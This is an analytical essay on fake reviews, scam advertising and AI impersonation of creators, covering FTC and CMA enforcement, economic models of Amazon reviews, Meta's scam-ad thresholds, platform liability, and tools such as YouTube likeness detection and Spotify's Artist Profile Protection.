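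The counts also don't show what share of offenders were pursued. The 32,000 people or firms pursued since 2020 average about 6,000 a year, across counterfeiting and several other offences. He and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sellers had sought reviews for as many as 4.5 million products in the Facebook groups within a year. Sellers often have many products, so the two numbers don't give a probability of being caught, but they suggest that a review buyer was unlikely to be. An effective deterrent might even produce a low count, because it would leave fewer people to pursue.

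### Fake-review laws in the United States

The FTC's fake-review rule took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and reviews by insiders who hide their connection. It also bans company-run review sites presented as independent, threats meant to suppress bad reviews, and the sale of fake followers or views. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), published by the public-relations trade site Everything-PR.

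A penalty that large could deter sellers if they expected to pay it. A seller who buys 20 reviews might make about $1,000 from them, in line with the 53-day example above. If the FTC counted each review as a violation, the maximum penalty would be over $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying it would wipe out the expected profit.

The FTC made its first sweep in December 2025, when it sent ten companies warning letters, which were not findings of guilt. Some had allegedly paid employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family, and some had reviews from people who had never used the product, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026).

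In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of relying on reviews by its own staff and on five-star reviews that customers wrote in return for free products or discounts. Truth in Advertising, a watchdog group, says the complaint describes several thousand staff-written five-star reviews that stayed on the company's website until at least November 2024. Even 1,000 violations would carry a theoretical maximum of $53 million. The final order set a $4 million judgment, but the FTC will suspend the rest once the company and its two principals have paid $750,000, because they can't afford the full amount. The settlement also covered false health claims, and the rule applies only to conduct after it took effect, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But the case still shows that L is limited, because a cheat can't lose more than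 they own. Beyond that point, only a higher chance of being caught adds to the deterrent.

In May 2026 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, joined Illinois in suing Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly created thousands of listings for home-repair firms that did not exist. The FTC says the company posted invented five-star reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that it also allegedly bought reviews and used pictures of real people to make its reviewers look genuine. The government is seeking civil penalties. According to the complaint, the business had operated since at least 2018, so even a heavy fine would come after eight years of income.

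Three more cases followed in the autumn. A federal court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, after the FTC accused it of not providing that help and of deceptive review practices (Newsroom America, *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026). Later in October, the FTC (2026) sued the operators of an alleged government-impersonation scheme over misleading promises and fake reviews. In November, SHEIN agreed to pay customers $100 million over claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken shipping promises, made purchase problems hard to resolve and misled people about its supply chains, according to Newsroom America.

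In all five cases of 2026, the review allegations come with other alleged deceptions, such as false health claims or services that never arrived. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had read the December letters as a sign that the FTC would enforce the rule for its own sake, not just when fake reviews turned up in other investigations, but the cases so far don't support that. A seller who buys 20 reviews for a decent product and does nothing else wrong has little reason to expect a lawsuit.

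Five cases in a year against 4.5 million products would put the odds at very roughly one in 900,000. The 4.5 million figure dates from 2020 and may be too high, but if it were a hundred times too high, the odds would still be one in 9,000, well short of the one in a thousand that would deter the seller in the example. Most of the sellers in the Facebook groups were in China, where the FTC would also have trouble collecting a fine.

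### The British ban

Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The ban also covers paid reviews that aren't clearly labelled, and publishers who hide negative reviews or show misleading star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. The maximum fine would be about £33 million for the funeral company Dignity, which has turnover of £326 million, and about £3.3 million for the food company Pasta Evangelists.

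Both companies are among the five that the CMA began investigating in March 2026. It is examining whether Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, whether Pasta Evangelists gave undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether the ratings system at the delivery service Just Eat inflated some scores. The other two are the car-sales site Autotrader and Feefo, which moderates Autotrader's reviews. In their case, the CMA is examining whether some one-star reviews were not published or counted. It has not concluded that any of the five broke the law.

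*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) is an account of the new regime by the CMA's head of consumer protection. All five review cases were still open in October 2026, a year and a half after the ban began. The CMA had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April, but those Cochrane itemises came from cases about online pricing. The CMA has shown that it will use its powers, which may make companies more careful about reviews too. But there is still no known case of the CMA fining a business for buying reviews under the new law.

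### Has anything changed?

The clearest response to British enforcement came from review publishers. The CMA checked more than 100 of them and sent advisory letters to 54, and 90% of those 54 made changes. Letters cost little, so the result is encouraging where companies want to obey the law. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many fake reviews the changes prevented, and a broker on Telegram would not respond to a letter in the same way.

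Trustpilot's removals are harder to interpret. The share of reviews it removed as fake nearly doubled in 2025, the first full year of the FTC's rule and the year the British ban began, but better detection could have caused that rise even if the laws deterred many people from posting fakes.

Cheats also get caught for reasons unrelated to enforcement effort. A Singapore car-detailing business posted AI-generated five-star reviews for two years, according to CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025). The regulator started investigating because a customer found a review under her name that she had not written, so the business might have avoided detection if it had used invented names.

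The 2020 study provides a baseline for a before-and-after test of the new laws. If sellers now face a greater risk, they should be making fewer requests than the 568 a day that each Facebook group averaged then, and reviewers should be demanding more than the $6.24 they were occasionally paid. The change should also be larger among sellers whom American or British regulators can reach than among those in Shenzhen. No such comparison seems to have been published.

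## Do marketplaces have an incentive to remove fakes?

Marketplaces hold most of the evidence and can impose most of the penalties, so deterrence depends on how willing they are to use them. Fakes earn marketplaces money. Amazon collects a fee when a recruited reviewer buys a product, and another each time the five-star review attracts a real customer. Amazon would have earned much of this anyway, because many of those customers would otherwise have bought an honest rival's product. It loses money later if disappointed shoppers stop believing the ratings and buy less.

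### Amazon with and without fakes

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) estimates two harms from fake reviews on Amazon. The direct harm, misinformation, occurs when fake reviews lead shoppers to buy a worse product. The indirect harm, mistrust, occurs when shoppers who know that fakes exist also discount honest ratings.

The study reuses the products that He and colleagues had linked to Facebook recruitment, along with their close competitors. According to an earlier draft, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), the researchers estimated sales from changes in the stock that Amazon displayed. They labelled a reviewer as fake if that person had given five stars to several products classed as having bought reviews. By that test, about 47% of the five-star reviews on the average such product were fake.

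To measure mistrust, the researchers paid 401 people, recruited through the survey site Prolific, to estimate the probability that sellers had bought reviews. Each participant saw ten real Amazon product pages on which the researchers had varied the star rating and the number of reviews. The average estimate was 42% for sellers who had bought reviews and 39% for sellers who hadn't, so participants could barely tell them apart. In a smaller follow-up, letting people read the reviews didn't help.

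The payment rule gave participants no reason to report their real beliefs. A participant who answered x% earned x cents if the seller had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if not. Someone who believed the chance was 40% would earn 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering 0%. Most people evidently didn't work this out, but the flaw matters because the rest of the model uses those beliefs.

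### How the model works

Gandhi and colleagues treat every review as either one star or five, and define a product's quality, q, as the chance that an honest reviewer gives it five stars. If a share θ of a product's reviews are fake, the chance that any given review is positive rises from q to θ + (1 − θ)q. Average quality was 0.41 for products whose sellers bought reviews and 0.64 for honest products. Survey participants guessed that 38% of a cheating product's reviews were fake. At that rate, 63% of the reviews on the average cheating product would be positive, so it would look almost as good as the average honest one.

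A wary shopper discounts what the ratings show. If R is the share of positive reviews, P is the probability the shopper gives to cheating, and Q is the quality the shopper would expect from a known cheat with that rating, then

expected quality = P × Q + (1 − P) × R

Suppose 80% of a product's reviews are positive. If the seller is honest, the product's quality is 0.80. If 38% of the reviews are fake, its quality is about 0.68. A shopper who thinks there is a 40% chance of cheating expects a quality of about 0.75, so an honest seller loses some sales. The full model also accounts for the number of reviews and the typical quality of each kind of product.

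Gandhi and colleagues then estimated how shoppers choose among products that appear together in Amazon's search results, or buy nothing, based on each product's expected quality, price, age and search position. For a typical product, a 1% rise in expected quality increased sales by about 1.5%, and a 1% rise in price cut them by about 1.4%. They used these estimates to simulate the market without the fakes, without the mistrust, and without either. In the simulations, sellers could change their prices in response, and lost sales could push a product down the search results the following week.

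UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units, and honest rivals 4.4% fewer, than they would have in a market with no fakes and no mistrust. In the 2024 draft, the figures were 25.4% and 4.1%. The table below uses the draft's results to show how each change would affect the actual market, which had both fakes and mistrust.

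| Change | Amazon's revenue | Shoppers' welfare | Honest sellers' profits | Review buyers' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes go and shoppers regain trust | +1.0% | +0.7% | +5.2% | −21.7% |
| Fakes go quietly and shoppers stay suspicious | −0.8% | +0.8% | +3.3% | −24.4% |
| Fakes stay but shoppers trust every review | +1.7% | −0.1% | +1.8% | +2.0% |

Quiet removal is the best of the three for shoppers and the worst for Amazon. Amazon loses the spending that inflated ratings encouraged and gains no trust in return. Shoppers gain because they buy better products and because sellers who can't stand out through ratings have to compete on price. Amazon would profit most if the fakes remained and nobody suspected them, although Gandhi and colleagues doubt this could last, since shoppers learn from bad purchases.

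The draft is inconsistent on whether fakes help Amazon overall. According to the text, they raise the company's revenue slightly, but in the results table, fakes and mistrust together cut revenue by about 1%. The 2025 version concludes that they "ultimately harm the platform", which agrees with the table.

Several assumptions affect these results, and the revenue changes are small enough for a different assumption to reverse them.

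- The model takes as given which sellers buy reviews. In reality, more sellers might cheat if shoppers became more trusting.
- Amazon earns a fixed share of sales. The model leaves out advertising fees, returns and the cost of enforcement.
- Shoppers can skip a purchase but can't abandon Amazon for years, so the model probably understates what lost trust costs.
- The sales data are from 2019 and 2020, but the survey of beliefs is from 2023, when shoppers may have been more suspicious.
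- Changes in a product's rating are treated as largely unrelated to other causes of changes in its sales.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that Amazon would profit most by advertising strict policing while removing only enough fakes to be credible. Amazon's published removal totals can't show whether it is doing this, because a company making a sincere effort to remove fakes should also want shoppers to know about it.

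Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews may also make fake reviews more valuable. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries give fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, products from sellers who manipulated reviews rose further in the sales rankings than competing products did. The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, but they got the same result under several assumptions.

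### What shoppers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) measured the harm to shoppers in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. In an experiment funded by Which?, they asked 10,000 British adults to choose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, with a chance of winning the one they chose. The five were all headphones, all dash-cams or all cordless vacuum cleaners, and Which? had rated one of them a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy".

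With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating its star rating added 5.8 percentage points and glowing fake reviews added about 6 more, roughly doubling the share. Clumsy fakes, including some in which the reviewer admitted to being paid, worked about as well as polished ones. If that holds on real sites, AI's better prose helps cheats get past filters more than it helps them persuade shoppers.

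To estimate what the mistakes cost shoppers, Akesson and colleagues asked another 1,000 people what they would pay for each product if they had full information. Fake stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. Gandhi and colleagues put the average loss on Amazon at 1% of a typical product's price or less. The gap is understandable because everyone in the experiment's fake-review groups faced a bad product with fake praise, while many real searches contain no such product. Prices in the experiment were also fixed, so honest sellers couldn't reduce the harm by cutting theirs.

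A warning that some reviews were fake, with tips on spotting them, cut the loss by 44% without removing any reviews. But a marketplace may not want to display such a warning, because in the simulations of Amazon, revenue fell when shoppers were more suspicious.

### Meta's scam advertisements

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters give rare evidence of how a platform weighs these costs. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, differs from a marketplace because its advertisers pay before anyone buys, but it faces the same choice about whether to remove a paying customer who may be a cheat. The Reuters investigation began in November 2025 and won a Pulitzer Prize.

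According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher. Likely scammers below that threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over six months. That limit covered revenue lost from blocking both scams and, by mistake, honest ads.

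Suppose a platform loses H by removing an honest customer and S by keeping a cheat. If the chance of cheating is p, removal makes financial sense when pS is greater than (1 − p)H, or when p is greater than H / (H + S). A threshold of 95% therefore fits a company that treats losing an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. S includes fines, lawsuits and lost users, minus whatever the cheat pays the platform. If the cheat pays enough, S is negative and removal loses money even when the platform is certain of the cheating.

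Meta had reason to think the penalties for running scam advertisements would be small compared with the revenue. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion in one document, while another listed revenue of $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskier scam advertisements. An account that spent heavily could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

A high threshold for a ban is defensible on its own, since automated systems penalise some honest businesses by mistake. Meta's treatment of advertisers below the 95% threshold is harder to defend. It could have paused their advertisements until they proved their identity, which would do little harm to an honest business. Meta had estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers it would then have to block. Charging suspects more discourages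 some of them, but it also lets Meta earn more from each scam advertisement that still runs.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Higher prices for suspected scammers were meant to make them less competitive, and in tests the prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced total revenue. He called an internal estimate that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of 2024 revenue "rough and overly-inclusive", but gave no corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall could reflect fewer scams or users giving up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

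### What has changed at Meta

Meta now verifies more advertisers. Sezen Yeşil, one of its policy directors, said in November 2026 that 50% of advertisers were verified, and the company's target is 90%, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Google said in 2025 that it had passed 90%. Meta told Reuters in late 2025 that verified advertisers brought in 70% of its revenue, but this can't be compared with the 50% because large advertisers are more likely to be verified. No published account seems to show whether the 95% threshold still applies.

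Legal pressure on Meta has also grown. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes preliminary EU findings that call for better advertiser verification and easier reporting. The European Commission considers the failures a breach of the Digital Services Act, but Meta can still contest the findings (15min, *EK*). Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, following suits by the Consumer Federation of America in April and California's Santa Clara County in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

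Lost trust seems to have put much less pressure on Meta. According to an internal memo described in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026), users distrusted the company but kept logging in. People may stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas a shopper can buy the same kettle elsewhere. Trust should therefore matter more to Amazon than to Meta, though Amazon's size and fast delivery may also keep distrustful shoppers from leaving.

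### Complaints as a weapon

Marketplaces rely on brands, sellers and shoppers to report fakes, but some of these people gain from reporting genuine goods. A rival can send a false counterfeit complaint in a few minutes, and it does the most damage right before a busy shopping weekend. AI makes this even easier because it can write a detailed and convincing notice.

In late 2023 Amazon penalised 3,415 users for this kind of abuse. That figure includes people who falsely accused others and people who kept contesting penalties against themselves, so it doesn't show how many sellers attacked their rivals. It also leaves out anyone who made only one or two false accusations, or whose false accusations Amazon accepted.

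Brands have a different motive. A trademark owner may want to remove a discount seller whose goods are genuine, because low prices undercut its approved dealers. Reselling genuine goods is often legal, but a counterfeit complaint can remove a listing faster than a lawsuit. The brand bears none of the reseller's losses if the complaint is wrong. Amazon's Project Zero requires that 90% of a brand's reports be accepted, which discourages careless reporting. But if Amazon accepts a false report and the reseller never appeals, that report improves the brand's record.

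Sellers can also attack competitors with fake reviews, but on Amazon this rarely pays, according to Gandhi and colleagues. The attacker pays full price for the rival's product, wins only some of the customers who turn away from it, and gives the rival a strong reason to investigate. Faking praise for one's own product is a better investment, especially if the product is cheap to make. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, a 2023 presentation by Gandhi and Hollenbeck, compares two products priced at $25. A fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales if the product costs $15 to make, and after 8.1 if it costs $20.

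Complaints from brands and celebrities also carry more weight than complaints from ordinary users. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures. The same incentive should lead marketplaces to work harder against counterfeits of famous brands than against fake reviews, whose victims are scattered shoppers who often never learn they were deceived.

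### How liability changes the threshold

The law can raise S, the platform's loss from keeping a cheat. In the United States, the main case on counterfeits is *Tiffany v. eBay*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2010. The jeweller Tiffany argued that eBay should be liable because it knew many of the "Tiffany" items on its site were fake. The court held that eBay would be liable only if it kept serving sellers when it knew, or had deliberately avoided learning, that their particular listings were counterfeit. Because eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported, it won on the trademark claims.

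That ruling makes notice and takedown central, because a report gives the marketplace specific knowledge. American copyright law has a similar effect by statute, protecting a site that hosts users' uploads if, among other conditions, the site promptly removes infringing material after a valid notice.

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they act quickly once they do. A sufficiently precise notice can count as knowledge. Platforms don't have to monitor everything, but the larger ones must suspend people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices, after warning them. Regulators can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

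Under American law, marketplaces face much less legal risk from fake reviews than from reported counterfeits, and scam advertisements are also treated more leniently than counterfeits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of what other people post, but it does not cover intellectual property claims. The FTC's fake-review rule also exempts sites that merely host other people's reviews.

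Lawsuits over scam advertising are testing these limits. The Consumer Federation argues that Section 230 does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta has asked a court to dismiss a scam-advertising suit, arguing that its terms never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In another case, two financial professionals sued over advertisements that impersonated them, and a federal judge in California called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

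Meta's AI tools could weaken its defence. Rhode Island alleges that they helped create some of the scam advertisements. When a Reuters reporter placed a test advertisement that promised impossible returns, Meta's software offered ten new versions, including one with the phrase "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Section 230 protects a site from liability for other people's content, and it is harder to argue that text written by Meta's own software is someone else's.

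### Too much removal or too little

Liability can lead a platform to remove too many listings. Suppose losing an honest seller costs a marketplace $19 and keeping a cheat costs it $1. The marketplace then does best to remove a listing only if it is more than 95% likely to be fake. If a notice adds $170 in expected legal costs for keeping a cheat, that threshold falls to 10%. The marketplace would do best to remove a listing that was 89% likely to be genuine, and a rival could exploit that by filing a false complaint.

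There is evidence of this effect. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, found that nearly 30% of the automated copyright requests they examined were of questionable validity. About one in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. Most of the requests concerned web search rather than shopping, and a questionable request isn't always wrong. In 2018 the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including lawful advertisements, after Congress removed some of Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking.

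The opposing argument is that platforms neglect fraud when they face no liability, and the strongest evidence for it comes from Meta. During 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Even so, Meta had shown that it could reduce the problem quickly, and it let much of it return.

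The same site can remove too many listings and too few fake reviews. When Amazon removes one seller's offer from a shared product page, another seller usually makes the sale and Amazon still collects a fee. Amazon therefore loses little by removing an honest seller, while a brand's notice exposes it to legal risk, so it has reason to remove too much. It has the opposite incentive with fake reviews, because nobody can easily sue over them and quietly removing them may cut revenue. Frequent reversals of listing removals on appeal and slow deletion of bought reviews both fit these incentives, although Amazon's detection software could also be the cause.

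Taiwan tried a narrower form of liability by requiring platforms to verify all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, it threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company complied. Such a rule requires a platform to check identities, which it can do reliably, without punishing it for every advertisement it misjudges.

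In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment scams fell 96% and impersonation fell 94% after measures that included verification, its own AI scanning system and a public reporting portal. But Meta's staff noted that the blocked advertisements ran more often in other countries, which moved both the revenue and the harm there. Neither Meta nor Taiwan seems to have published how many honest advertisers the checks shut out.

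## How are creators impersonated with AI, and what do platforms do about it?

Taiwan's rule works because a platform can check who is paying for an advertisement. Streaming services and online bookshops have a harder job, because whoever supplies a song or an e-book also enters the artist's or author's name, and AI can now generate a plausible work to go with it. Platforms have responded with bans on cloned voices, face-matching software and limits on uploads, but most of these measures take effect only after the creator notices a fake and complains.

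### Four different acts

Independent musicians usually send their recordings to a distributor, such as DistroKid or CD Baby, rather than uploading them directly to Spotify. The distributor passes each recording to the streaming services with a list of the artists' names. An impostor who lists a real singer's name can get a song onto that singer's page. Spotify then announces it to the singer's followers as a new release.

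Someone can sell under a creator's name without such a page, for example by publishing an e-book with a known author's name on the cover, which readers find when they search for the author. Cloning a voice or face copies the person rather than the name, and some people who do this say openly that the result is AI. A picture can also imitate an illustrator's style without using the illustrator's name, face or any existing drawing.

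| Act | Do platforms forbid it? | What software can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading to a creator's page | Yes | New releases that list the creator's name |
| Selling under a creator's name | Yes, if it misleads buyers | The name, although honest people share names |
| Cloning a voice or face | Spotify bans it without permission, and YouTube may remove it on request | A resemblance to a reference recording or picture |
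| Imitating a style | Mostly no | The artist's name in a title or description |

Permission matters in the first three rows, but software can't detect it. Spotify acknowledges in *Music that impersonates another artist's voice* that it doesn't know whether a familiar voice comes from an approved collaboration, so it acts on claims from the artist or their representative.

### Four cases

In July 2025 a fan congratulated the English folk singer Emily Portman on a new album, *Orca*, which she had not made. Someone had put ten AI-generated songs on her streaming pages, with titles she might have chosen and a voice like her own. Portman told the BBC that some services removed the album quickly, but Spotify took three weeks. Another fake album appeared under her name within days of the first.

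In August 2023, a reader alerted the American publishing expert Jane Friedman to about half a dozen books on Amazon. They carried her name, and she believed AI had written them. Amazon asked for a trademark registration for the name and closed the case when she said she had none. The books disappeared within about a day of her blog post, which drew wide attention. Amazon's brand registry also depends on trademarks, which suit companies much better than authors.

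The YouTube star MrBeast fared better in October 2023, when a TikTok advertisement showed an AI version of him offering iPhones for $2. TikTok said it had removed the advertisement within a few hours. Other removals probably take at least that long, since advertisements get more scrutiny than ordinary uploads and MrBeast could complain to an enormous audience.

The slowest of the four cases involved visual art. In May 2024 the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams complained publicly that Adobe Stock, a marketplace for licensed pictures, was selling AI images labelled as being in Adams's style, and Adobe then removed them. The estate said it had first contacted the company about nine months earlier, in August 2023. Adobe already barred contributors from using artists' names this way, but was slow to enforce the rule.

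All four cases made the news, which probably sped up at least two of the removals. They can't show how long a typical creator waits, and no platform seems to publish that figure for impersonation.

### Why a fingerprint misses a new song

Fingerprint matching compares an upload with a library of known works. A common method for music starts with a chart of which frequencies are loud at each moment. The software marks the peaks, pairs up nearby ones, and stores each pair's two frequencies and the time between them. When someone uploads a recording, the software looks for the same pairs in the library. If hundreds of them appear in one known song with the same spacing, the upload contains that song. The method still works with some noise or compression because the loudest peaks usually remain detectable.

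A new song in a cloned voice has a new tune, words and timing, so the peaks in its audio fingerprint don't match those of any existing recording. The fingerprint is designed to tell recordings apart, so it discards most of the patterns that recur across a singer's recordings and give the voice its character. Even when the real singer records an old song again, the new take may not match.

Under American copyright law, the rights in a sound recording explicitly exclude independent recordings that imitate it, however closely. This limited what Universal could do about "Heart on My Sleeve", an original song released in April 2023 with AI copies of the voices of Drake and the Weeknd, both Universal artists. Universal got the video removed from YouTube with a copyright claim over a short recorded phrase that introduces the work of the producer Metro Boomin. It couldn't have made that claim if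 the song's maker had left the phrase out.

### How face matching works

Likeness matching looks for a person instead of a work. Typically a neural network, trained on many pictures of many people, turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers. Training pushes pictures of the same person towards similar lists, whatever the lighting or angle. To compare a reference face u with a face v from an upload, the software can calculate

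similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software reports a match when the score is above some threshold. Voice matching uses the same method with lists calculated from speech or singing, but effects, backing instruments and the difference between a person's speaking and singing voices make it harder.

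The threshold matters because the software makes so many comparisons. YouTube said in 2025 that people upload more than 20 million videos a day. If the software confused a creator with a stranger in one video out of a million, that creator would get about 20 false matches a day. A higher threshold would reduce these but miss more fakes in which the face is blurred, small or badly copied.

YouTube describes its likeness detection as similar to Content ID, its fingerprint system, except that it searches for faces. It scans each new video once, at upload, which suggests that a creator who enrols today won't get matches for fakes uploaded last year. The creator sees the matches and can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. Matches may include genuine clips, which YouTube won't remove under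 its privacy rules, so the software evidently can't always tell a real face from a generated one.

To enrol, a creator must be over 18, give YouTube a government-issued identity document and record a short video of their face. YouTube also uses images of the creator's face from their uploads. It keeps the video, the legal name and the face data for up to three years after the creator last signs in, unless they withdraw. Creators can choose whether YouTube may also use the data to improve its matching software. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports privacy advocates' concern that the scheme could normalise handing biometric data to large platforms. Creators who publish under a pseudonym have a further reason to hesitate, because they must give YouTube their legal name.

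YouTube has widened access to its likeness detection tool in stages. It opened the tool in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their channels, then added a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026 and Hollywood celebrities in April. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that entertainers didn't need a channel and that four talent agencies and management companies supported the scheme. A gradual rollout to other adult channel owners began in May. Until then, according to PPC Land, smaller channels had no tool on the platform for finding AI videos of themselves.

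YouTube doesn't automatically remove videos that its deepfake detection tool matches to a creator. It allows parody and satire, as Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) notes, and its staff decide each case. Amjad Hanif, the company's vice president of creator products, said in March 2026 that creators made very few removal requests because most matches were "fairly benign or additive", according to Techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. At that point the tool mostly served established creators, who may attract more tributes and jokes than scams. Requests could also be few because the tool misses the worst fakes. YouTube hasn't published the number of requests or the tool's error rates.

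At the time of the May expansion, the tool still searched only for faces, though YouTube had said it hoped to add voices during 2026. Creators can report a cloned voice through the privacy process, but they have to find it themselves. The tool doesn't help illustrators, or narrators who never appear on camera.

### Spotify's rules and controls

Spotify's current policy dates from September 2025. It prohibits any song that uses a clearly recognisable replica of an artist's voice without permission, even if the uploader calls it an "AI version" or leaves out the artist's name. The rule applies however the replica is made, so a human mimic could break it too. Some parody is exempt. A similar rule for podcasts covers a creator's voice, image and other identifying features, according to Spotify's *Podcast content that impersonates another creator’s likeness*.

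The policy deals with voices after a complaint. On 17 November 2026, after an eight-month test, Spotify also opened Artist Profile Protection to all artists, giving them a way to control what appears on their page. Artists who turn it on get a notice when someone delivers music under their name and can remove themselves from it. A song they remove themselves from no longer counts towards their statistics or gets recommended to their listeners. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists*, reports Spotify's claim that no other streaming service offers this much control.

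If the artist does nothing, the song goes live on their page. In an earlier version of the test, Spotify kept unreviewed releases off the artist's page. That gave better protection against impostors, but musicians who forgot to approve a song could disrupt their own release date, as CD Baby warned its customers. Spotify kept the stricter rule as an optional setting. Artists who choose it get a code, called the artist key, to share with distributors they trust, and Spotify automatically approves releases that carry it. Anyone who obtains the key can get past the check, so artists have to keep it secret.

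The default suits busy musicians who read their notifications, but it doesn't help artists who no longer check them. Hans (2026), in *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes*, gives the example of Moke, a Dutch band that stopped some time ago and whose page has since gained releases by AI artists. Hans notes that some wrong releases appear because two acts share a name, not because of fraud, but a band that no longer manages its page can't remove either kind. Removing a release from one service also doesn't affect the others. RouteNote, another distributor, reminds musicians that a song they decline on Spotify can still come out elsewhere.

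In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in twelve months. This is its best-known figure, but it has little to do with impersonation, since the category includes duplicates, mass uploads and very short songs. Spotify again gave the figure as "over 75 million" in an October 2026 statement. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) also reports that Spotify had taken more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations and labelled thousands of profiles as AI personas. These profiles aren't a count of impostors, because a labelled persona may be an invented singer who copies nobody.

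In 2025 Spotify promised to treat all music equally regardless of the tools used, and not to rank songs lower because their makers had disclosed AI use. By the summer of 2026, however, it had decided to keep AI personas out of recommended playlists. Musicians who use AI for one instrument can still say so in the credits, and Spotify distinguishes them from wholly artificial acts. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) describes a system that relies partly on artists' own answers, but keeping AI personas out of these playlists gives the people who run them a reason not to disclose.

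### Books and pictures

In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, began requiring publishers to disclose AI-generated text, images or translations in their books, even if they edited the output heavily. They don't have to disclose using AI to brainstorm or to correct their own writing. The same month, Amazon limited each account to three new titles a day.

Amazon's limit of three books a day still allows more than 1,000 a year, which is more than any human author needs, so it mainly stops bulk publishing. An impostor needs to publish only one book under the author's name. The disclosure rule is no better suited to stopping impersonation, because shoppers couldn't see the answers when Amazon introduced it, and an impostor would presumably also lie about using AI. Both rules would have done little for Friedman, whose case depended on whether Amazon would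 accept that she owned her name without a trademark.

Etsy, a marketplace for crafts and art, has allowed AI art since it revised its standards in July 2024, provided the seller wrote the prompts and says in the description that AI made the picture. It also banned the sale of prompt bundles. The rule on AI art covers only how sellers make a picture, so they can still imitate a living illustrator's style. Adobe Stock is stricter. Its contributors can't use artists' names in prompts or titles, though they can describe a style in other words.

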